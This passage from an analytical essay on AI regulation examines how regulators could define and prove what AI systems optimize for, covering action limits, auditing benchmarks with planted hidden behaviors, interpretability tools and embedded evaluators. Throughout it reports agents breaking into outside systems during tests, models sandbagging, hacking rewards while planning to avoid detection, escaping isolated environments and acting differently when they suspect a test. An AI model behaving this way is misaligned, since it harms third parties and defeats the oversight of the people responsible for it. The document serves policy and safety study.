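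The lawyer's case for precision is stronger. Courts can tolerate vague terms in ordinary criminal law because society survives a wrong verdict. Companies also treat fines as a cost of business and work up to the edge of a rule, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of their taxes. If companies managed to avoid 80% of an AGI ban, the ban would be a failure. The post also criticizes the AI Act as a model because the Act's prohibitions don't stop a company from developing a banned system internally.

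The post recommends banning precursors, as nuclear agreements do. It cites limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. For AI, its illustrative examples include a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

The comparison with plutonium makes the AI rule look easier to enforce than it is. An inspector can weigh plutonium reliably, but to find out whether a model can copy itself, an inspector has to get it to try, and a model that recognizes the test might do badly on purpose. A capability test also needs a finished model, while Cohen and colleagues want to stop developers before they build one. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use, which is why proposals that set out to avoid compute as a measure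 keep returning to it. The lawyer predicts that policymakers left to themselves will choose a compute cap because it is the easiest proxy to measure, and Cohen and colleagues chose something close to one.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, shares the fear of long-term planning agents but thinks training compute is a poor way to identify the dangerous ones, because much of their reasoning ability comes from compute they use after training. Counting that compute instead wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can store the results of one long search and reuse them later, or train itself to do in one step what used to take a hundred.

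Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Developers would first remove any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a weapon. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or writing a document, are normally harmless one at a time, but thousands of them chosen to serve a goal might together have consequences nobody foresaw. Safety researchers usually judge an action by the state of the world in which an agent takes it. Osogami argues that nobody can observe the whole state of the world, whereas an agent's actions are easy to record.

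The limit would rise with experience. If there were enough evidence that every sequence of 99 actions carries a very low risk, sequences of 100 would count as low-risk and agents could carry them out. Longer sequences would not be allowed until there was enough evidence about sequences of 100. A developer would submit a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences, and a regulator would decide whether to allow deployment.

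This rule has some advantages over the ban in *Science*. It applies to a distilled model as much as to a large one, and nobody has to determine what the agent is pursuing or whether it "plans". A company can't escape the rule by describing its design aims differently. But the rule limits the commercial value of agents, since customers buy them to avoid supervising each step. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

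But a company could change what counts as an action. An agent might take 500 steps to rename 500 files, or write one program that renames them all. METR notes that agents often write code in one go where a person would work through several attempts, and that this is a large part of why they are faster. A more capable agent may therefore do more within the same limit. Osogami would let regulators count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, but regulators would then need a rule for programs that make ten thousand calls after the agent starts them.

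The evidence is a bigger problem. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million sequences ends in disaster, a developer needs to observe about 3 million sequences without a disaster, and even then must assume that future sequences will resemble past ones. Osogami himself warns that an agent could behave well until a certain date, or until nobody is watching. A clean record of short runs would be weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

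The scheme also relies on a person reviewing the agent's work carefully. With a limit of 200, a run of 2,000 actions needs nine approvals, and a tired employee can give all nine without checking. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut down at the limit. Separate software would be safer, because an agent that resists human control is the least likely to stop itself. Several agents could also combine by chance while each stays within its limit, and Osogami says he has no solution to that.

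### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026 several agents did serious harm while pursuing ordinary goals. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. In September it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. Each model's exercise was to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

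The assigned task was legitimate, and security researchers set exercises like it every day. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It faulted them for recklessly trying to solve the exercise even when this could hurt someone, and for explaining away evidence that the systems they encountered were real.

A rule prohibiting dangerous goals would have caught nothing here, even if an official had read the company's memos. The design aim was to measure the models' skills, the written objective was to find the hidden information, and as far as Anthropic could tell, the models pursued just that.

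Supporters of the ban in *Science* can fairly reply that they never said the goal had to be bad. The models sought unauthorized access because it would help them finish an innocent exercise, which is a small version of what the article predicts. If the ban covered these models, it would also have prevented the incidents, but only by stopping anyone from building the models. The resemblance is limited, however, because none of the models is reported to have tried to take control of its reward or prevent a shutdown. One repeatedly tried to abandon its task, and another stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real.

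An OpenAI case comes closer to the argument about reward. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part in an attack, and that METR inferred they wanted to understand how the test was scored. Breaking rules to learn about their own scoring is at least related to the behavior Cohen fears. But noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so any motive inferred from them is uncertain.

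The incidents support Cohen's doubts about testing, though they were less dramatic than what he imagined. Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem because nobody had tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. In simulated versions the company built later, the model behind the most serious incident did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had said it thought some part of the situation was fake. These agents behaved worse when they suspected a test, whereas Cohen worries that agents will behave better. In the original incidents, they treated real systems as part of the exercise. A regulator who sees only test results would struggle to know whether they overstate or understate the danger.

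Osogami's limit might have helped, depending on where it was set. One model committed to its harmful plan at its 67th action. Two others reached what Anthropic treats as the decisive point at their 764th and 1,816th actions. A limit of 500 actions would have brought in a person before those two went wrong, but not before the first did. The person would also have had to notice the danger. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the first model's actions when the model's claims that everything was simulated were left in, and about 50% when they were removed.

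Rules about the test itself would have addressed the problem more directly. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the fault lay in the supply of evaluations, since one outside partner had built all of them. A law could require testers to isolate models that run without their usual safeguards and to list the systems those models may attack. Anthropic's prompts contained no such list, and one model became much less likely to continue when the company added clues that the model had no authorization.

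But bad configuration is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions.

Training also mattered, and a rule about what developers optimize for might have helped. Anthropic had prepared some exercises that rewarded a model for giving up when it could not complete a task without breaking a rule. It left them out of the final training of the model behind the worst incident, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such exercises scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, while the released model scored 4.1. An inspector could check a developer's records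 to see whether the written training objective rewards an agent for stopping as well as for finishing.

Cohen and colleagues would consider both that question and an isolation rule inadequate, because both assume that the agent can't defeat the precautions. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

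## Whether an inspector can tell what a system optimizes for

A rule about what developers reward in training works only if an inspector can find out what they reward. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) are optimistic about this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where discrimination is illegal but hard to prove. A manager who turns down a qualified woman may lie about the reason, or may not know it. Recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé, according to eye-tracking research the paper cites, and nobody can reliably reconstruct afterward how they weighed what they saw.

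An algorithm leaves better evidence of what it optimizes for. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" produces the screener by searching past data for the rule that best predicts some outcome. Someone has to choose that outcome. A police department that wants "good officers" might choose the number of arrests an officer makes or the officer's rapport with the community, and it will hire different people depending on the choice. An inspector can look up this written objective and ask whether it was reasonable.

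The inspector only has to run the screener, not understand it line by line. With a loan score, the inspector can change only the postcode in a rejected applicant's file and see whether the score changes. If a bank claims that its score predicts default as well as possible, the inspector can also train another score on the same loans, using the same facts and outcome. If the new score reaches 0.85 on the measure used for Poretschkin's scorecards and the bank's reaches only 0.75, the bank was either careless or pursuing another goal. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this check to catch a firm that deliberately builds a poor predictor because the errors hurt one group.

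These checks depend on records. The paper proposes that the law require companies to store their training data and every other component of the algorithm, and warns that without such safeguards, detecting discrimination could become even harder. Lawsuits can reveal some of this information, as when Meta, TikTok and Google had to describe their ranking systems in the SB 976 litigation.

### Auditing a model before anyone uses it

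A trained lending model is a complete rule before it is applied to any applicant, unlike a loan officer's judgment. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) argue that regulators should make use of the stage between training and deployment. Rules set before training, such as a ban on certain inputs, are rigid because nobody yet knows what the data will show. Penalties for bad results are blunt because a lender with a sensible model may still get bad results in a recession.

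Their example is a lender choosing between a risky model, which approves many borrowers, and a conservative one. The regulator's payoff from risky lending is 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, while its payoff from conservative lending is 2 in either. The lender always earns more from risky lending. A quarter of the time, the training data show that a bad economy is certain. Otherwise, the chance of a good economy is two thirds. The table assumes that an audit reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.4.

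| What the regulator does | What the lender does | Value to the regulator after audit costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always uses the risky model | 2.00 |
| Heavily penalizes bad results | Always uses the conservative model | 2.00 |
| Audits every model before use | Uses the risky model unless the data predict a bad economy | 2.35 |
| Audits the lender's choice only after a bad result | The same | 2.65 |

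The last policy is the cheapest because the threat of an audit makes the lender comply, and the regulator has to audit only a quarter of the time. That works for loans, where society can absorb some bad results. With the agents that Cohen and colleagues fear, waiting for a bad result would defeat the purpose of regulation, so a regulator would have to pay for an audit every time.

Gillis and colleagues also recognize that a regulator may see only a simplified description of a complex model, such as a list of its most important variables or its decisions on a few test cases. The description has to preserve the difference the regulator cares about, because an audit can't tell the risky and conservative models apart if they look alike in it. An expert can probably guess which differences matter for a credit model, but choosing a few revealing test cases is much harder for a chatbot that accepts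 any text.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Kleinberg and colleagues write that a training algorithm has "no ulterior motives or hidden agenda". This is a fair description of a program that fits a loan-scoring model, and they say that other kinds of algorithms need a separate analysis. A system that learns to act can come to pursue something that was not part of its reward. In what researchers call goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for.

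*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained the agent on levels with the coin next to the right-hand wall, then placed the coin at random. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it ran to the end and missed the coin because it had learned to run right instead of looking for it.

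An inspector who read the reward code would have found nothing wrong with it, since the developers wanted the agent to collect the coin and rewarded it for doing so. More tests on levels like those in training wouldn't have helped either, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the wall both score 10 on every one. The two agents behave differently only when someone moves the coin, so the inspector has to think of the wrong goal before testing for it.

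Once the inspector has thought of an alternative goal, a few tests can provide strong evidence for it. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would still miss it in 10% of the altered levels through clumsiness, while an agent that seeks the wall would miss it in 80%. If the agent misses the coin in eight levels out of ten, that result is about 800,000 times as likely if it seeks the wall. But this calculation compares only the two goals the inspector considered. An agent that simply moves right whenever it can would produce much the same result, yet it would behave differently from a wall-seeking agent in a level where the wall was on the left.

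An inspector can also examine training records. The failure became less common as the researchers varied the coin's position more during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins scattered across the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect coins anywhere in it. An inspector can therefore look for features that never varied in training and treat them as places where the learned goal may be wrong. For example, a companion app's test users may all have been cheerful adults.

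### A high score earned the wrong way

The CoinRun agent lost points by pursuing the wrong goal, but a system that hacks its reward, like the robot vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust, scores well. For example, a coding model might receive a reward for each test its program passes. If the program has to recognize prime numbers and the tests use 7, 10 and 13, the model can write one that just stores the three correct answers, which passes every test but fails on 17.

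Here the fault lies in the written objective, so an inspector who reads it has some chance of spotting the fault. There is recent evidence that the problem persists in advanced models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. A tool that translates the model's internal states into text indicated that the model was also working out how to avoid detection.

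Joint work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research comes closer to measuring a learned goal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that this work showed models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. The grader is whoever or whatever scores the model's work. Models can also put the grader's preferences ahead of what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. Testing models when the grader's preferences conflict with the user's instructions serves the same purpose as moving the coin, because it separates two aims that training normally rewards together.

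This gives some support to the premise of Cohen and colleagues' main example, that an agent trained with rewards will pursue reward. It also means that a regulator could prove what the company was aiming for and what reward it used, and still be wrong about how the model will behave when nobody is scoring it.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a hidden behavior in a model and seeing whether someone else can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, trying to make the user emotionally attached, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

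The first way of planting a behavior was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 showed the behavior. The researchers then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

An inspector who asked for the training formula would have learned almost nothing about the planted behavior. The team used standard training to imitate text, with the same formula whether the planted behavior was flattery or loyalty to Russia. Much of what matters about a language model's written objective is in the data, so an inspector has to see the data too.

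Even then, the relevant examples may be hard to find. Half of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behavior. If a company instead mixed 3,000 such conversations into 30 million others, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic warns that in practice the data responsible for a behavior may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible.

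Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025, for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic has since explained that the interpretability tools that worked in its earlier experiments did so by helping auditors trace odd behavior back to the training data. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a different game the same year and found that black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

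*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an automated investigator, a smaller Claude model that chats with the target and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The investigator succeeds if another language model judges any guess correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
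| Chat, plus the target's answers after an adjustment meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the target had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that made the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many pieces of raw text for the target to complete | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, an auxiliary model generated the prompts. These tools require more control over the input than a normal chat window allows, but a company can provide that control without handing over the model. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some targets and made the investigator slightly worse on others, and none did as well overall as the three best black-box tools. This is fairly good news for regulators, because companies have less reason to refuse the most productive kind of access.

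The results also varied with the target's training. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group of models and 22.2% against the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behavior from demonstrations and were then penalized in training for confessing it. No tool raised the success rate on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles a future model that becomes misaligned unintentionally, and they suspect that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. In an earlier exercise, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviors, so a single success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the targets.

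Detection also depends on whether a behavior appears in ordinary conversation. The investigator reliably identified the models that tried to make users attached just by chatting with them. This is useful for a rule like China's, because a companion app that pursues dependence with everyone will probably show it. Another target gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely noticed this when it could only chat. When a tool made the target write the user's messages, the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up and identified the behavior in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on the two versions with the weaker training against confession. A chatbot that manipulates only vulnerable users, like the one trained by Williams and colleagues, could also go unnoticed in ordinary conversation.

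These success rates don't show how often a regulator's accusation would be correct. An investigator allowed ten guesses can succeed with one right guess, whereas a regulator has to make one accusation and defend it. The adjustment for honesty also made models admit to faults they didn't have. If 5 of 100 models on the market had a hidden aim, a tool that found 58% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would make about 12 accusations, and only 3 of them would be correct. An inspector could still use such a tool to decide where to look, provided the inspector then confirmed the behavior with separate tests.

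### Translating a model's internal states

An inspector might avoid some of these problems by looking inside the model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain information that may never appear in its answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a second language model, the oracle, trained to answer plain questions about the first one's activations. In one test, the first model had learned a secret word and had also learned not to say it. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks.

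Anthropic's autoencoders describe a model's activations in writing, without needing to be asked questions. One copy of the model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which pushes the first copy to put more information into the text. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Without seeing the data that had implanted the motivation, an auditor identified it 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

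That is a real advance, but an auditor who is right 13% of the time gives a wrong answer or none in about seven of every eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include the right answer about three quarters of the time, but the auditor would still have to work out which answer was right.

The descriptions can also be false. In one case the tool reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but there is no transcript of a model's motives to check a description against. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a related weakness in activation oracles, which don't give the confidence estimates an auditor needs. Training an oracle for the case at hand may not solve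 this, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that extra training on models with secret words can leave the oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

The tools have been more useful for showing that models recognize tests. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although its output never mentioned this suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. A model may also recognize a regulator's examination, which is Cohen's worry about testing. Suspecting a benchmark is harmless in itself, though, and the tool may be wrong in some cases.

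Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that should be useful within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier. Anthropic already uses text-based tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary safeguard. A court shouldn't rely mainly on such tools if the people with the best access to the models don't.

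### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor.

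METR tried a broader approach in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

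A finding of "plausibly" is reasonable in a risk assessment but would not be enough for a conviction. METR's motive category also covers whether agents might attempt harmful actions, which is easier to establish than what they ultimately optimize for. The companies took part voluntarily. They could withdraw without public notice until they approved the release of their information, and they could redact it. METR admits that the need for good relations affected its judgment calls, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

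In September 2026 the leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

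OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company. They will study whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control, which requires looking at what the training rewards. They will also examine OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models, and whether anyone could detect models reasoning about subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the program falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged.

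These assessors will probably learn more about training objectives than any regulator has so far. However, the companies invited them, and a company under investigation might not. Apollo Research proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. A legislature could make this compulsory. If a company had to declare "we do not reward this model for longer conversations," an inspector would have a specific statement to check, and the company's executives would have a reason to make sure it was true.

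### What a regulator could prove today

A regulator with the right to demand records could usually prove a system's written objective. For a loan score, the regulator would need the code, the past loans, the definition of default and the finished model, and an inspector could repeat the training on a laptop. For a feed, the regulator would also need the weights and their history. For a language model, the regulator would need the reward code, any separate model that scores its answers, the instructions for human raters, the training data, and logs showing that the company used all of these in the actual run. Repeating that run would usually be too expensive, so the proof would depend on logs that the company couldn't easily alter.

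A regulator can prove a design aim when people have left evidence of it. It would need internal messages, the results of experiments on users, the criteria for approving new versions, and testimony under oath. The written objective can also help. Suppose a company says it wanted satisfied users, but its own experiment showed that giving comments more weight kept teenagers up past midnight and made them less satisfied. If the company raised the weight anyway, a court can infer that user satisfaction was not its aim. Without such records, a regulator would have the same trouble proving intent that discrimination law has with the manager's six-second decision.

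No one can yet prove what goal an advanced model has learned to the standard a court would want, even with access to its weights. But a regulator can prove how the model behaves in specific situations. To do so, the regulator would need the version that customers use, with the company's hidden instructions, as well as permission to run thousands of varied conversations and the ability to write the opening of the model's replies. If a chatbot encouraged a drug habit in 450 of 500 conversations with simulated users who described themselves as lonely, and in 5 of 500 with users who didn't, the regulator could prove that it treats users who say they are lonely differently. The regulator would not have to establish whether the chatbot optimizes for users' dependence, high ratings, or something no one has thought to test.

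## Eight systems tested against seven definitions

A regulator who can prove how a chatbot behaves still needs a law that covers the chatbot. The easiest way to compare the definitions is to apply all of them to the same systems. Suppose these eight are in use:

- A benefits office scores claims in a spreadsheet. An official chose the points by hand, and the office suspends any claim above 50 as possible fraud.
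- A court uses a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested, and a judge sets bail with the result in view.
- A video app ranks posts for a 15-year-old Californian by predicted likes, comments and viewing time.
- A rival app shows another 15-year-old the newest videos from accounts she follows, and plays them automatically.
- A route planner searches a road map for the quickest drive across town.
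- A companion chatbot runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer distilled from a frontier model and then trained on users' ratings.
- A general language model, sold mainly for programming, took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.
- An agent learned by reinforcement learning to run an online shop at a profit over a whole year. Its training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

In the table, the column on predictive decisions uses the three criteria of Wang and colleagues, and the column on dependence uses Article 10 of China's Measures. The last column uses Cohen's definition of a long-term planning agent but omits the condition that the agent be "sufficiently capable". "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could argue either side.

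| System | EU list, 2021 | EU final text | 10^26 line | Predictive decisions | SB 976 | Dependence ban | Long-term planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spreadsheet | Arguable: "knowledge-based" | Out: rules set "solely by natural persons" | Out: compute | Out: no machine learning | Out: no "media" | Out: no emotional interaction | Out: no plans |
| Re-arrest regression | In: "statistical approaches" | Arguable: "infers" | Out: compute | In: predicts a person's future | Out: no "media" | Out: no emotional interaction | Out: no plans |
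| Engagement-ranked feed | In: "machine learning" | In: "infers" | Out: compute | Arguable: decision about a person | In: "prioritized" | Out: no emotional interaction | Out: no plans |
| Chronological feed with autoplay | Out: no listed technique | Out: only sorts and filters | Out: compute | Out: no prediction | In: "automatically played" | Out: no emotional interaction | Out: no plans |
| Route planner | In: "search and optimization" | Arguable: "infers" | Out: compute | Out: no decision about a person | Out: no "media" | Out: no emotional interaction | Out: "long time horizon" |
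| Companion chatbot | In: "machine learning" | In: "infers" | Out: compute | Out: no decision about a person | Out: not "shared by users" | Arguable: "service objectives" | Out: "long time horizon" |
| Coding model | In: "machine learning" | In: "infers" | In: compute | Out: no decision about a person | Out: not "shared by users" | Out: work assistant | Arguable: "designed to" |
| Shop agent | In: "reinforcement learning" | In: "infers" | Out: compute | Out: no decision about a person | Out: not "shared by users" | Out: no emotional interaction | In: "long time horizon" |

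Of the 56 cells, 15 are "in", 35 are "out" and 6 are arguable. The benefits spreadsheet can stop someone's rent money, but it is the only system that no definition clearly covers.

### The spreadsheet and the regression

California's definition comes closer to covering both. State agencies must report "high-risk" automated decision systems. The law defines automated decision systems as processes derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issue a score, classification or recommendation to "assist or replace" human discretion. The re-arrest regression meets that definition even though a judge makes the final decision. Whether the spreadsheet does depends on whether adding up an official's points counts as "data analytics".

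Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend heavily on who applies the definition. In the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026), none of the 197 agencies that responded reported a high-risk system. The department's later *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) lists six in use, including one that looks for fraud in unemployment claims. Six other agencies reported systems but withdrew them after deciding that the systems did not meet the definition.

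Some of the six systems were not new. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state's prisons have used COMPAS for at least a decade, and that a fraud detection system at the employment department paused benefits for 600,000 Californians over the 2020 holidays. The state's count rose from none to six mostly because agencies classify their own systems, and a neutral reviewer might have reached a different number each time.

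The regression might fall outside the definition in the EU's final text because the method is old. The European Commission suggests that long-established use may indicate that a method does no more than basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. If courts had relied on a flawed method for re-arrest scores for twenty years, its age would help its supplier argue that the Act doesn't apply.

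### The route planner, the feeds and the agents

A simple route planner stores the map as junctions and roads with driving times. It keeps extending the quickest partial route until one reaches the destination. It could count as AI because it searches encoded knowledge, or the Commission's guidelines could exclude it because it uses an established optimization method or a rule of thumb.

Adding machine learning might not settle the question. The guidelines also exclude a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth, because it performs about as well as established methods. The same argument could apply to a planner that learned to predict road traffic. The answer matters more to a supplier of ambulance dispatch software than to a commuter.

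The engagement-ranked feed fits the rule on predictive decisions better than Wang and colleagues probably intended. The app uses machine learning to predict what a particular teenager will do, and acts on the prediction. It is debatable whether choosing her next video is a decision "about" her. Wang and colleagues were concerned with bail, loans and jobs, so a drafter who adopted their criteria would need to list the kinds of decision that count.

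SB 976 covers both feeds. The second company can leave its scope by turning off autoplay, but the first would have to stop using the teenager's history.

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the EU's list of techniques was too broad and might also leave loopholes. Both concerns were right, since the list covers a harmless route planner but leaves out a feed that plays one video after another to a child. The feed sorts videos by date, which is not a listed technique.

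Only China's specialized rule gives an uncertain result for the companion chatbot. The ban was written for this kind of product, but a developer that trained only for good ratings can deny that it aimed to make users dependent.

The compute threshold covers the coding model but not the shop agent. The planning definition clearly covers the shop agent, because a year of running a shop is a long horizon on any reading. It may also cover the coding model, but the words "designed to" leave that open to dispute.

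### Counting false alarms and misses

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort the harms that AI laws address into six groups, including biased decisions, security threats and psychological harm. They argue that a rule is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm. The next table therefore judges each definition only by the harm it was written to address, so a law on bail decisions isn't marked down for failing to prevent a cyberattack. A false alarm is a system that is "in" but doesn't pose that harm, and a miss is one that is "out" but does. Arguable cells count as neither.

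| Definition | Harm its authors had in mind | Systems that pose it | False alarms | Misses | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list, 2021 | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | All but the route planner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EU final text | The same | All but the route planner | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10^26 line | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | Coding model, shop agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
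| Predictive decisions | Unjust decisions based on faulty scores | Spreadsheet, regression | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SB 976 | Overuse and poor mental health among minors | Both feeds, companion chatbot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dependence ban | Emotional dependence on a humanlike service | Companion chatbot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-term planning agent | Loss of human control | Coding model, shop agent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eight cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate the definitions but do not measure how often the definitions go wrong. There is only one false alarm because the route planner is the only plainly harmless system on the list. If one of the feeds were replaced with the homework site that shows a ninth-grader other students' algebra, SB 976 would also have a false alarm. The planning definition would have one if the shop agent were replaced with a program that schedules power station maintenance over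 thirty years. In the real economy, harmless regressions and planners far outnumber dangerous ones.

The misses are somewhat more informative, since one example is enough to show that a definition has a gap, though not how much the gap matters. In most of them, a system causes the harm in a different way than the drafters pictured. A hand-written formula refuses people just as a learned one would. A chatbot can keep a teenager up as late as a feed can, and the findings in the California Legislature's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* concern a youth mental health crisis that either could cause.

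Some of the judgments behind the counts are open to dispute. California's legislature evidently thought autoplay harmful, so the chronological feed counts as posing the harm. If it doesn't pose the harm, SB 976 has one more false alarm and each EU definition has one fewer miss. The shop agent counts as dangerous only because we assume it is capable enough to evade its owners. In his interview with Jakub Kraus, Cohen pointed out that whether an agent can do this also depends on the world around it, because people could make their systems harder to take over. If they did, flagging an agent that is dangerous today might be a false alarm in ten years.

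Some errors are also more serious than others. If the EU's definition covers a route planner by mistake, its maker will usually not have to do anything, because route planning for commuters is not a high-risk use. If the proposal in *Science* covered a system by mistake, nobody could build that system. Wrongly leaving a system out is also worse for a defendant in jail than for a teenager who watches ten extra videos.

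### What it costs a firm to get out

Tax lawyers use the word "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply it to the EU's AI Act. They look for changes that would save a firm money and obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, so the savings could be large.

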